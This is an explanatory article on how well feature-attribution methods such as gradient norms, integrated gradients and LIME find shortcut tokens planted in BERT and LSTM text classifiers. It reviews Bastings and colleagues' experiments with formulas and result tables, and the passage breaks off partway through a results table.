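# How reliably feature-attribution methods recover planted spurious features in text classifiers

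## Shortcuts in text classifiers and the methods used to look for them

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a website comment. Developers build one by training a neural network on thousands of texts that people have already labelled, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not the pattern is sensible. If every negative review in the training data mentioned the same actor, the actor's name would predict the negative label as well as the criticism does.

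Feature-attribution methods, also called salience or saliency methods, are a common tool for catching this kind of error. They score each word of an input by its importance to the prediction, and a developer checks whether any of the highest-scoring words look out of place. But the many methods often produce conflicting rankings, and nobody knows the right ranking for an ordinary classifier. Some researchers get around this by planting a cue in the training data and checking which methods rank it first.

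### How a text becomes a label

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it in the network. All later steps are arithmetic on these lists, which are also called vectors.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the tokens in order and updates a memory vector at each one. Learned gates control how much of the old memory is kept, how much of the new token is added and how much of the result is passed on. A final layer turns the resulting summary of the text into a score. A bidirectional LSTM makes one pass from left to right and another from right to left, then combines their outputs.

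A transformer processes all the tokens at once through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes an average of information from all the positions, weighted by the attention weights. The layer adds the result to the position's existing vector (a residual connection), rescales the vector (layer normalisation) and passes it through a small network. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, learned general patterns of language by filling in hidden words in a large body of text. Developers then train it further on their own labelled examples. For classification, BERT's final score is computed from the last-layer vector of a special token at the start of the text. Much of the evidence on planted cues comes from LSTMs and BERT, although both are old designs.

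With two possible labels, the network's raw score f, or logit, can be any number, and the sigmoid function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) converts it into a probability. Attribution methods explain that one number. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that generative language models have no such fixed target, because they produce one token after another and each new token is both an output and an input to the next step.

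### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task and may not hold in other data. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe it as a decision rule that nobody would expect to hold if the data changed slightly. They mention two well-known cases. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. These classifiers rely too heavily on negation, so a "not" in the text pushes them towards "contradiction" even when the sentences don't conflict. Toxicity classifiers rely too heavily on words for social groups. If a word such as "gay" appears often in abusive comments, a classifier can learn to treat the word itself as abuse and flag people who are only describing themselves.

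Some shortcuts consist of several tokens. According to work that Bastings and colleagues cite, BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a phrase like "3 out of 10". The "3" alone would not have this effect, nor would the same tokens scattered across the text.

A developer who already suspects a particular cue hardly needs an attribution method. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical cancer detector trained on X-rays, some of which carry a timestamp from a specialist cancer centre. Anyone who knows about the timestamp can run the detector on images with and without it and compare the results. Attribution methods are for finding artefacts that nobody anticipated, and they are useful for this only if they don't miss the features that matter.

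### The methods and their formulas

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the embeddings of the n tokens and f for the classifier's score. The simplest methods start from the gradient of the score with respect to one token's embedding:

gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is a vector with as many components as the embedding, and each component gives the rate at which the score changes when that number in the embedding changes slightly. A ranking needs one number per token, so something has to collapse the vector. With d components, the usual choices are:

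- L1 norm: Σⱼ |gᵢⱼ|
- L2 norm (Grad-L2): √(Σⱼ gᵢⱼ²)
- mean: (1/d) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ

The L2 norm is the length of the gradient. When a token's embedding moves by a very small step, the largest possible change in the score is this length times the size of the step. Neither norm is ever negative, so neither shows whether a token supports the label or counts against it. The mean keeps a sign, but positive and negative components cancel, so a gradient of (5, −5) has a mean of zero even though its length is about 7.

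Gradient times input is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

gᵢ · xᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

The result can be positive or negative. In a linear model, it equals the token's exact contribution to the score. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that in any other model it is only a first-order estimate.

All these scores depend on the gradient at a single point, and that can go badly wrong where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the function climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the variable gets no credit for a change it produced alone. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input b, which stands for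 absent information, to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

In the flat example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in f. In general, the attributions over all the tokens add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging the gradient over a finite number of steps, often between 20 and 300.

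The weak point of integrated gradients is the choice of baseline. A black image can serve as the baseline for images, but text has no obvious blank equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested embeddings of all zeros for text, while other researchers use the average embedding, or the embedding of a mask token or of the token for unknown words. The choice changes the attributions, which Sarpong and Commey illustrate with the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each variable receives ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first variable receives 0 and the second receives 1.

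A smaller choice is whether to attribute the raw score or the probability. The gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the raw score. That multiplier is the same for every token in a text, so switching between the two doesn't change the ranking by gradient or by gradient times input. For integrated gradients, the multiplier varies along the path, so the ranking can change.

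LIME needs no gradients at all. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced it as a way to explain any classifier by approximating it, near one input, with a simple model. For text, the program makes many copies of the input with random subsets of tokens removed, records the classifier's output on each copy, and fits a linear model to the results. If zᵢ is 1 when token i is present and 0 when it is missing, LIME chooses weights w to minimise

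Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ]²

where π(z) gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. The weight wᵢ is the token's score. "Removed" can mean deleted outright, or replaced with a mask token or an unknown-word token.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the classifier's score when only the tokens in the set S are present. The Shapley value of token i is

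φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In plain terms, add the tokens one at a time in a random order, note how much the score changes when token i arrives, and average over all the orders. The exact calculation needs 2ⁿ evaluations, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, roughly one sentence of a film review. Practical versions sample instead. One of them, KernelSHAP, is LIME with a particular choice of π and no penalty on the weights.

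Attention weights, finally, come free with a transformer. The weight that position i gives to position j in one attention calculation is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √m) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √m)

where q and k are vectors of length m that the layer computes at each position. The weights from one position add up to 1, which makes them look like shares of importance. But the standard BERT computes 144 such sets of weights (12 layers with 12 attention heads each), so an analyst has to decide which to use or how to combine them, and a large weight shows only that information flowed from a token, not what later layers did with it. An LSTM can have an attention layer on top as well. Researchers dispute how far any of these weights explain a prediction, partly because quite different weights can leave the prediction almost unchanged.

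### Two tokens, two rankings

Two of these methods can disagree even when both are calculated correctly, as a small example shows. Suppose a linear classifier scores the text "great film". Each token's embedding has two components, each position has its own pair of weights, and the score is the sum of the two dot products. Because the model is linear, the gradient of the score with respect to each token's embedding is the pair of weights at that token's position.

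| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Mean | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 1.5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| film | (2, 1) | (3, −4) | 7 | 5 | −0.5 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

The total score is 7. "Film" ranks first by either norm of the gradient, while "great" ranks first by gradient times input. The gradient for "film" is long, but the word's embedding is almost perpendicular to it, so their dot product is small. Replacing the embedding of "great" with a zero vector lowers the score from 7 to 2, while doing the same for "film" lowers it only to 5. However, a step of length 0.1 in the most effective direction changes the score more for "film" (0.5) than for "great" (about 0.22).

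In this example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline give exactly the same scores as gradient times input. LIME (without a penalty) and SHAP do too if a zero vector replaces each missing token. With a baseline of (1, 1) for both tokens, integrated gradients instead give "great" (1, 2) · (2, 0) = 2 and "film" (3, −4) · (1, 0) = 3, which reverses their order even though the classifier and the text are unchanged.

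### Disagreement on a real classifier

Attribution methods can disagree just as sharply on a trained network. Bastings and colleagues ran four methods on a BERT sentiment classifier, using one sentence containing the token "eastwood". Grad-L2 gave that token the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in between. A developer checking whether the classifier had learned to associate certain people's names with a label could take these results as evidence either way.

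*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar disagreement on a tweet. Sarpong and Commey report that when Krishna and colleagues compared six methods across four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical order).

Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because methods with different baselines or different notions of absence measure different things. The arithmetic in the two-token example supports this. It is less clear that this conclusion helps the developer, who wants to know whether the classifier depends on the name. That question has an answer, and a method that puts a decisive token at the bottom of the ranking has failed at the task, even if its definition is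 coherent.

### Checking a method without an answer key

Finding out which methods fail requires comparing their scores with what the classifier actually used, but ordinary data has no record of this. The shortcuts that developers most want to find are by definition unknown, as Zhou and colleagues observe, so they cannot be used to check the scores.

Attribution scores can instead be compared with human judgement. As one of their measures, Atanasova and colleagues computed how well each method's ranking recovered the words that annotators had marked as justifying each label. They noted that high agreement need not mean the scores explain the model's predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction that most later work uses between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how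 accurately it represents the model's actual reasoning. They wanted human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

The two properties conflict when a classifier relies on a shortcut. An annotator who is asked why a review is positive marks "dazzling" but not "eastwood", so a method that correctly showed the classifier's reliance on "eastwood" would score lower against the annotator's choices.

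Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions also does not show whether the explanations reflect how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

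Deletion tests avoid relying on human opinion by removing the top-ranked tokens and measuring how far the classifier's confidence or accuracy falls. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the two standard forms. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the highlighted tokens, and sufficiency is how well the prediction holds when only those tokens remain. Atanasova and colleagues masked tokens in steps of 10 per cent, from the highest-scored down, and summarised the fall in performance as the area under a curve.

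These tests can give misleading results when cues are redundant. Zhou and colleagues use the logical OR function, which outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so the test marks whichever input is removed first as useless, although both matter equally and Shapley values would give each of them ½. Removing both together would reveal the dependence, but the tester would have to know in advance to group them. Real shortcuts probably often behave like this. A favourable review that ends with "9 out of 10" usually contains praise as well, and a classifier that relies on the rating when there is one may fall back on the praise when there isn't, so deleting the rating would not change the label.

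Deletion tests can still be wrong when the model is retrained after each deletion. If the original classifier used one feature and the retrained one reaches the same accuracy with another, the test wrongly rejects the attribution to the first feature.

Deletion also produces texts unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the score may drop because the input is unusual, not because an important feature is missing. They had found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a fault in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead. The objection also applies to LIME and SHAP, which compute their scores from texts with parts removed. A method that masks tokens presumably also has an advantage in a test that masks tokens.

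Recent definitions of faithfulness try to incorporate these lessons. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a stated set of changes to the model or its input. The definition requires agreement, meaning that the attribution scores must predict the effect of each change to within a set tolerance, and validity, meaning that training must have prepared the model for the altered states. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which concerns explanations that language models write of their own behaviour, more loosely requires a faithful explanation to help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Both definitions are easier to check than the 2020 wording because we can observe how a model responds to a changed input, but not its "actual reasoning".

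The standard methods are not guaranteed to meet the two conditions. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, but a developer usually wants to know the effect of removing or replacing a word, so agreement may fail. SHAP and related methods depend on stand-ins for missing tokens that may never have appeared in the classifier's training data, so validity may fail. Madsen and colleagues, who build models with explanations built in from the start, use these problems to argue for such models, but they grant that each after-the-fact method can succeed in principle. Experiments are needed to establish whether one does on a particular classifier.

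To test attribution methods with a planted shortcut, researchers add a cue to the training data, show that the classifier depends on it, and see where each method ranks it. The result does not depend on annotators' judgment, and removing the cue does not create an unusual input, because the classifier has trained on texts with and without it. The experiment can also show how faithful a method is for a given model and task. Jacovi and Goldberg urged researchers to measure this instead of collecting counterexamples. They expected every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies and therefore loses information.

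## One planted marker word in review and comment classifiers

The main experiment of this kind on text classifiers dates from 2021, and Bastings and colleagues published the final version at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, in December 2022. It covers three shortcuts. In the simplest, a single made-up word determines the label. The other two depend on pairs of words and were harder to find. A word that determines the label alone is about the easiest target for an attribution method, so a method that misses it is a poor choice for debugging.

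### Planting the marker

The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut and decide what it will look like in the text.
2. Add synthetic examples containing the shortcut to a real dataset, and build a separate test set in which every text contains it.
3. Train two classifiers of the same architecture, one on the mixed data and one on the original data.
4. Check that the classifier trained on the mixed data uses the shortcut.
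5. Rank the tokens of each synthetic test text with every attribution method.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens.

For the single-token shortcut, Bastings and colleagues added two new tokens to the vocabulary, #0 and #1, one for each label. To make a synthetic example, they drew a text from the real dataset, picked one of the two tokens at random, inserted it at a random position and set the label to match. The positive example "a charming and fun movie" might become "a charming and #0 fun movie" with a negative label.

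The original examples kept their labels, so the classifier still had to learn ordinary sentiment or toxicity as well as the marker. This mixture was deliberate, because earlier researchers had tested attribution methods on wholly artificial data. It is easier to be certain which features matter in such data, but the findings may not carry over to classifiers trained on real text.

Three datasets supplied the real texts:

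- SST2 contains single sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average, with equal numbers of positive and negative labels.
- IMDB contains whole film reviews, about ten times as long, also balanced.
- Toxicity contains comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, of very varied length. Only 9 per cent are toxic.

The datasets also differ in how the text determines the label. A film review's label reflects its dominant sentiment, so many words contribute to it, whereas a single abusive phrase makes a comment toxic even if the rest is polite.

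The two architectures were a bidirectional LSTM with about 5.4 million parameters and the standard BERT with 109 million. On the original test sets, the LSTM reached 87.8 per cent accuracy on SST2, 91.9 on IMDB and 92.5 on Toxicity, while BERT reached 93.1, 93.5 and 93.2.

### Data staining, an earlier design

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) had already trained a known flaw into a text classifier to test explanations. They changed labels and left the texts alone. They picked two words at random, found every training review that contained both, and gave all of those reviews whichever label had been rarer among them. If the words were "cotton" and "candy" and most such reviews were negative, all of them became positive. A classifier trained on this data should call a review positive because it contains both words, and a faithful explanation should rank those two words at the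 top.

Real words tend to occur with related words, which can distort the scores. Reviews that mention cotton candy probably also mention fairs and children, so the classifier might learn to rely on "fair". A method that correctly identified "fair" would then score lower. Sippy and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random words so that this problem would affect all the methods equally. In the simplest case, where two words always occur together, the chance that one method loses to an equally good rival in all n repetitions is 1/4ⁿ. They advised using the scores only to compare methods, never as absolute measures of faithfulness.

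A made-up marker such as #0 avoids the difficulty. No other word appears with it more often than chance would predict, so the classifier has nothing to use in its place.

Sippy and colleagues also accepted weaker evidence that a classifier had learned the planted rule. They required it to agree with the rule on at least 90 per cent of the affected reviews, and average agreement was 95 per cent. Their classifiers ranged from logistic regression to a small neural network and used only which words a review contained, not their order. They compared LIME and SHAP with a greedy procedure that removes whichever word changes the output most. The greedy procedure recovered the planted words best in most cases, but it did badly on decision trees, as SHAP did on gradient-boosted trees.

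Sippy and colleagues first tried single words and found no significant differences between the methods. Their reported experiments used pairs, although Bastings and colleagues describe the work as limited to single tokens. A one-word test did prove hard enough to separate good methods from bad ones when it was run on LSTMs and BERT and included gradient-based methods.

### Proving that the classifier uses the marker

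Most of the proof comes from two measurements on the fully synthetic test sets. Classifiers trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7 per cent, and in most cases 100 per cent, while those trained on the original data scored 50 per cent.

The second figure confirms that the rest of the text is no help. The marker was chosen at random, so a sentence full of praise is as likely to have a negative label as a positive one, and any classifier that ignores the marker will be right about half the time. Suppose a classifier follows the marker in a fraction q of the texts and is right in half of the others. Its accuracy is

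q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

An accuracy of 99.7 per cent therefore requires q to be about 99.4 per cent. The classifiers followed the marker almost without exception.

The third measurement, accuracy on the original test sets, hardly fell, so both markers must have mattered. A classifier with the rule "positive if #1 is present, otherwise negative" would score 100 per cent on the synthetic test without using #0, and an attribution method that gave #0 no credit would be correct. But that classifier would also label every ordinary review negative, and its accuracy on the original SST2 and IMDB reviews would drop to about 50 per cent.

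The argument is weaker on Toxicity, because a classifier that called every comment without #1 harmless would be right on about 91 per cent of ordinary comments, not far below the 92.5 and 93.2 per cent that the two architectures reached. However, for the LSTM, gradient times input ranked the marker first in practically every synthetic comment, which is some evidence that both markers had an effect.

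Even if a classifier uses the marker, the marker may not be the word that should rank first. In about half of the synthetic film reviews, the marker matches the review's sentiment. If "dazzling" outranks the marker #1 in a review that the classifier labels positive, the ranking is not obviously wrong, because both words support that label. Where the marker contradicts the review, it has to outweigh the rest of the text, so the case for ranking it first is much stronger. Bastings and colleagues got very similar results in a second set of tests where the marker always contradicted the original label, so this ambiguity does not seem to have affected the scores much.

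Tests of this kind cannot check how a method ranks the remaining tokens. A method that ranked the marker first and ordered the rest at random would still get a perfect score.

### Two ways to score a ranking

Suppose there are N test texts. Let Pᵢ be the set of k planted tokens in text i, and let topᵣ(i) be the r tokens that the method scores highest. Precision at k is the average fraction of planted tokens among the top k:

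precision at k = (1/N) Σᵢ |topₖ(i) ∩ Pᵢ| / k

Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must read, on average, to have seen all the planted tokens:

mean rank = (1/N) Σᵢ min{r : Pᵢ ⊆ topᵣ(i)}

With one planted token, k is 1, so precision is the share of texts in which the marker ranks first. Mean rank is the marker's average position in the ranking.

Here is an invented sentence that a classifier labels negative because of #0, with scores from two imaginary methods:

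| Token | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| slow | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| but | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| honest | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| #0 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| film | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Method A ranks #0 first, which gives a precision of 1 and a rank of 1. Method B ranks "honest" and "slow" above #0, which gives a precision of 0 and a rank of 3. A random ranking of these six tokens would have an expected precision of 1/6 and an expected rank of 3.5.

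If "slow" were also part of the shortcut, k would be 2. Method A would still have a precision of 1, and its rank would be 2. Method B would have one of the two planted tokens in its top two, so its precision would be ½, and its rank would be 3.

Precision counts a marker in second place as a complete miss, although a developer who reads the top three tokens would see it. Mean rank gives credit for near misses, but a few texts with the marker ranked last can dominate the average, especially in long reviews.

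For methods that produce signed scores, Bastings and colleagues ranked the tokens with those that supported the predicted label at the top. A marker with a large score of the wrong sign therefore ranked at the bottom.

### Which methods put the marker first

The table gives precision for the single-token shortcut, with mean rank in brackets. The integrated-gradients rows use attributions of the raw score, and the LIME rows use the unknown-word token in place of removed tokens. The random baseline is for the LSTM.

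| Method | BERT, SST2 | BERT, IMDB | BERT, Toxicity | LSTM, SST2 | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.95 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.37 (2) |
| Gradient, L1 norm | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.96 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.29 (2) |
| Gradient mean | 0.41 (12) | 0.41 (132) | 0.41 (48) | 0.28 (7) | 0.25 (152) | 0.59 (6) |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 (17) | 0.59 (106) | 0.41 (33) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
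| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 (16) | 0.59 (105) | 0.41 (33) | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.71 (2) | 0.99 (1) | 0.69 (4) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| LIME, 100 copies | 0.89 (1) | 0.91 (3) | 0.67 (6) | 0.98 (1) | 0.92 (2) | 0.93 (1) |
| LIME, 1,000 copies | 0.97 (1) | 0.99 (2) | 0.98 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
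| Random | – | – | – | 0.06 (11) | 0.00 (120) | 0.03 (27) |

For BERT, the norm of the gradient was clearly the best gradient-based method for finding the marker. It ranked the marker first in 99 per cent of texts on all three datasets, even in IMDB reviews, where the random baseline for the LSTM placed the marker around position 120. It and two other methods need the least computation of any in the table, just one gradient calculation per text. Its scores have no sign, which researchers had sometimes given as a reason to dismiss it, but this did not hurt its ability to find the marker in BERT.

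Gradient times input showed the opposite pattern. It was perfect on the LSTM but missed the marker in most BERT texts on SST2 and Toxicity, including 71 per cent of SST2 sentences. A developer who tested it on an LSTM and then moved to BERT would have had no warning of this failure.

The mean ranks reveal something about these misses. On SST2, the marker came first in 29 per cent of BERT's texts, yet its average position was 17. For both to hold, its average position in the remaining texts must have been

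(17 − 0.29 × 1) / 0.71 ≈ 23.5

in sentences that average about 20 tokens, or somewhat more after BERT splits rare words into pieces. So when the marker was not at the top it was usually close to the bottom. The same calculation for Toxicity gives a position of about 55, and a random mean rank of 27 on the LSTM implies comments of about 53 tokens. Gradient times input apparently did give the marker an extreme score much of the time, but often with the wrong sign. Anyone who inspected both ends of the ranking would have noticed it, although they would have taken it for evidence against the label it had in fact produced.

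The gradient norm's poor result for the LSTM on Toxicity is a much milder failure. Precision was only 0.37, meaning the marker ranked first in just over a third of comments, but its mean rank was 2. When the marker was not first, it was typically second or third, so someone who looked at a handful of top tokens would rarely have missed it.

With an all-zeros baseline, integrated gradients behaved like gradient times input, with nearly perfect scores on the LSTM and identical scores to the simpler method on BERT. The mask-token baseline helped BERT greatly, especially on IMDB, but on SST2 and Toxicity the marker still failed to come first in about 30 per cent of texts. Bastings and colleagues also tried the padding token, which normally fills out short inputs. With BERT this gave 0.79 on SST2 but only 0.28 on IMDB and 0.36 on Toxicity. With the mask baseline, attributing the probability instead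 of the raw score lowered BERT's results to 0.48 on SST2, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.27 on Toxicity. No version matched the gradient norm across the three datasets.

LIME was the only method to reach a precision of at least 0.97 in all six combinations. It did so with 1,000 altered copies of each text, which requires running the classifier a thousand times per text. Using 3,000 copies raised precision by at most 0.02. With 100 copies, LIME missed the marker in a third of the toxicity comments given to BERT. Deleting tokens worked slightly less well than replacing them in most combinations. With deletion and 3,000 copies, LIME's precision for BERT was 0.94 on SST2, 1.00 on IMDB and 0.94 on Toxicity.

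Taking the mean of the gradient's components did badly almost everywhere. On IMDB with the LSTM, it ranked the marker 152nd on average, worse than a random ranking would. In work from about the same time, Pezeshkpour and colleagues recovered planted single-token shortcuts in SST2 in only 12 to 13 per cent of cases. Bastings and colleagues attributed this to the use of the mean for both plain and integrated gradients. That is probably part of the reason, but it can hardly be all of it, since the plain gradient mean reached 0.41 on SST2 in Bastings and colleagues' own experiment.

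In a plain-language post on Google's research blog, Filippova and Ebert, two of the paper's five authors, concluded that attribution methods find single-token shortcuts easily. This is true of LIME on both architectures, gradient norms on BERT, and gradient times input and integrated gradients on the LSTM. It is too generous for the table as a whole, because on BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline, both standard choices, put a word that decided the label in first place only 29 to 59 per cent of the time.

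The same account recommends the gradient norm for verifying that a BERT classifier has not learned simple or harmful patterns. The experiment only partly supports this recommendation, because it measured how often a marker reached the top of the ranking when the classifier depended on one, but not how often the method raised false alarms. False alarms are possible because every ranking has a token in first place, even when the classifier has learned no shortcut.

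### A marker in language inference

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) also used data staining, to test a method for explaining why a classifier chose one label instead of a particular alternative. The task was natural language inference, in which a classifier labels the relation between a premise and a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The researchers added an opening word tied to the label to every hypothesis. In one version, the hypotheses in all the entailment examples began with "Indeed," and all the others with "Though,". The word identified entailment perfectly but did not help distinguish contradiction from neutral.

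They trained RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on the altered data. In 10 per cent of the training examples, they replaced the opening word with a mask token so that masked inputs would not be new to the classifier. To score a word, they masked it and measured how far the balance between two labels shifted, using only the part of the classifier's internal representation that separates those labels. The opening word should rank first when it marks one of the two labels, and another word should rank first when it marks neither. On a sample of 1,000 examples, the ranking was correct in 98.45 per cent of cases with entailment as the marked label, 96.9 per cent with contradiction and 96.1 per cent with neutral.

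These figures show that a masking method can recover ordinary words as reliably as LIME recovered invented ones. The evidence that the classifier used the marker is weaker, though. Jacovi and colleagues report accuracy above 97 per cent on the altered data, but the marker always agreed with the true label, and the same network trained on unaltered data reached 90.1 per cent. The classifier could therefore have judged many examples correctly from their content. They acknowledge that it may not have fully used the marker in every case, and expected some misses for that reason. The marker was also always the first word of the hypothesis, so its position was as predictable as its wording.

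### How far one trained classifier can be trusted

All the figures from Bastings and colleagues come from one trained copy of each classifier and a single run, and retraining may change the rankings. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that were identical except for the random starting weights of the layers on top of the pretrained network. For texts on which both classifiers gave the same prediction, they compared the top quarter of tokens from each, measuring overlap as the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For BERT on SST2, the overlap was 63 per cent for the gradient norm and 53 per cent for integrated gradients.

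Retraining probably affects a planted marker less than that, because no other word can substitute for it. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundancy is one cause of the disagreement, since a review often contains several words of praise and two classifiers can rely on different ones. A gap as wide as 0.99 against 0.29 is also unlikely to be due to chance in one run. Smaller differences are less reliable, such as the one between LIME's 0.97 and the gradient norm's 0.99 on SST2, or between the L1 and L2 norms for the LSTM on Toxicity.

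They also repeated the comparison with an untrained classifier, which had random weights in its top layers above an intact pretrained BERT. With the gradient norm, the trained classifier's top tokens on SST2 overlapped 69 per cent with the untrained classifier's, slightly more than with its trained twin's. With SHAP, the overlap was 23 per cent with the untrained classifier and 63 per cent with the twin. The gradient norm may therefore partly reflect properties that a token already has in BERT before any training for the task.

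The marker might score so highly only because it is a newly invented token, whose embedding could stand out for lack of pretraining. One could check this by inserting the markers into texts and ranking them with the classifier trained only on the original data, which never learned to associate them with a label. An ordinary rank there would be solid evidence that the gradient norm follows what the classifier has learned, while a first-place rank would make the 0.99 weaker evidence for that.

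Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, reviewed several ways of testing attribution methods and judged the planted-shortcut approach the most valid. But they objected that a classifier and its explanations may both behave very differently on texts with a planted cue than on texts without one. In their view, the approach can show only whether a method detects known spurious cues. Their own test, which needs no planted cue, masks the highest-ranked tokens, retrains the classifier, ranks the remaining tokens again and repeats. Across eight datasets, with an LSTM and RoBERTa, they too found that the most faithful method depended on the model and the task.

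## Planted word pairs: when context or order decides the label

Real shortcuts often take more than one word, and a method that finds a lone marker may miss half of a pair. Bastings and colleagues tested this with the other two shortcuts in their experiment. In the token-in-context shortcut, #0 or #1 sets the label only if another invented token, "contoken", appears in the same text. In the ordered-pair shortcut, #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first sets the label. The two tokens of a pair stand at most 50 tokens apart. These invented examples show how each label comes about:

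| Shortcut | Text | Label | What sets the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token in context | a charming #0 and fun contoken movie | negative | #0, because contoken is present |
| Token in context | a slow #1 and tiresome contoken movie | positive | #1, because contoken is present |
| Ordered pair | a charming and #0 fun #1 movie | negative | #0 comes first |
| Ordered pair | a slow #1 and tiresome #0 movie | positive | #1 comes first |
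| Incomplete pair | a charming #0 and fun movie | positive | the review's own words |

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes an IMDB classifier that had learned to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", which depend on both context and order. The planted pairs are a looser version of this, since their words don't have to be adjacent as the words of a rating are.

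### Why the tokens also appear alone

Bastings and colleagues also inserted one token of the pair at random into some of the original texts, without changing the labels. They wanted to keep the synthetic texts from looking so unusual that the classifier would treat them differently. The lone tokens also make two simpler rules produce errors during training. Without them, #0 would appear only alongside contoken, so a classifier could learn that #0 means negative and ignore contoken. With the ordered pair, it could follow the first marker in the text and ignore the second.

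The accuracy checks do not fully confirm that the classifiers avoided the simpler one-token rules. Every text in the synthetic test set contains a complete pair, so a classifier that followed either rule would still score 100 per cent. BERT probably did not follow one, because the best attribution method ranks both tokens highest almost every time. The evidence for the LSTM is more mixed. Some of its low attribution scores may come from the classifier relying mostly on one token, not from a failure of the attribution method. Measuring accuracy on texts with only one of the two tokens would show whether each classifier had learned to use the pair.

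### Results on BERT

The table gives precision for BERT, with mean rank in brackets. With two planted tokens, the best possible mean rank is 2. Integrated gradients explain the raw score, and LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text.

| Method | SST2, context | SST2, order | IMDB, context | IMDB, order | Toxicity, context | Toxicity, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) | 0.87 (2) | 0.96 (2) | 0.99 (2) | 1.00 (2) |
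| Gradient mean | 0.44 (21) | 0.42 (21) | 0.38 (203) | 0.41 (206) | 0.45 (70) | 0.44 (72) |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 (17) | 0.31 (24) | 0.35 (214) | 0.50 (189) | 0.43 (88) | 0.47 (69) |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.58 (13) | 0.71 (6) | 0.62 (110) | 0.61 (82) | 0.50 (63) | 0.47 (40) |
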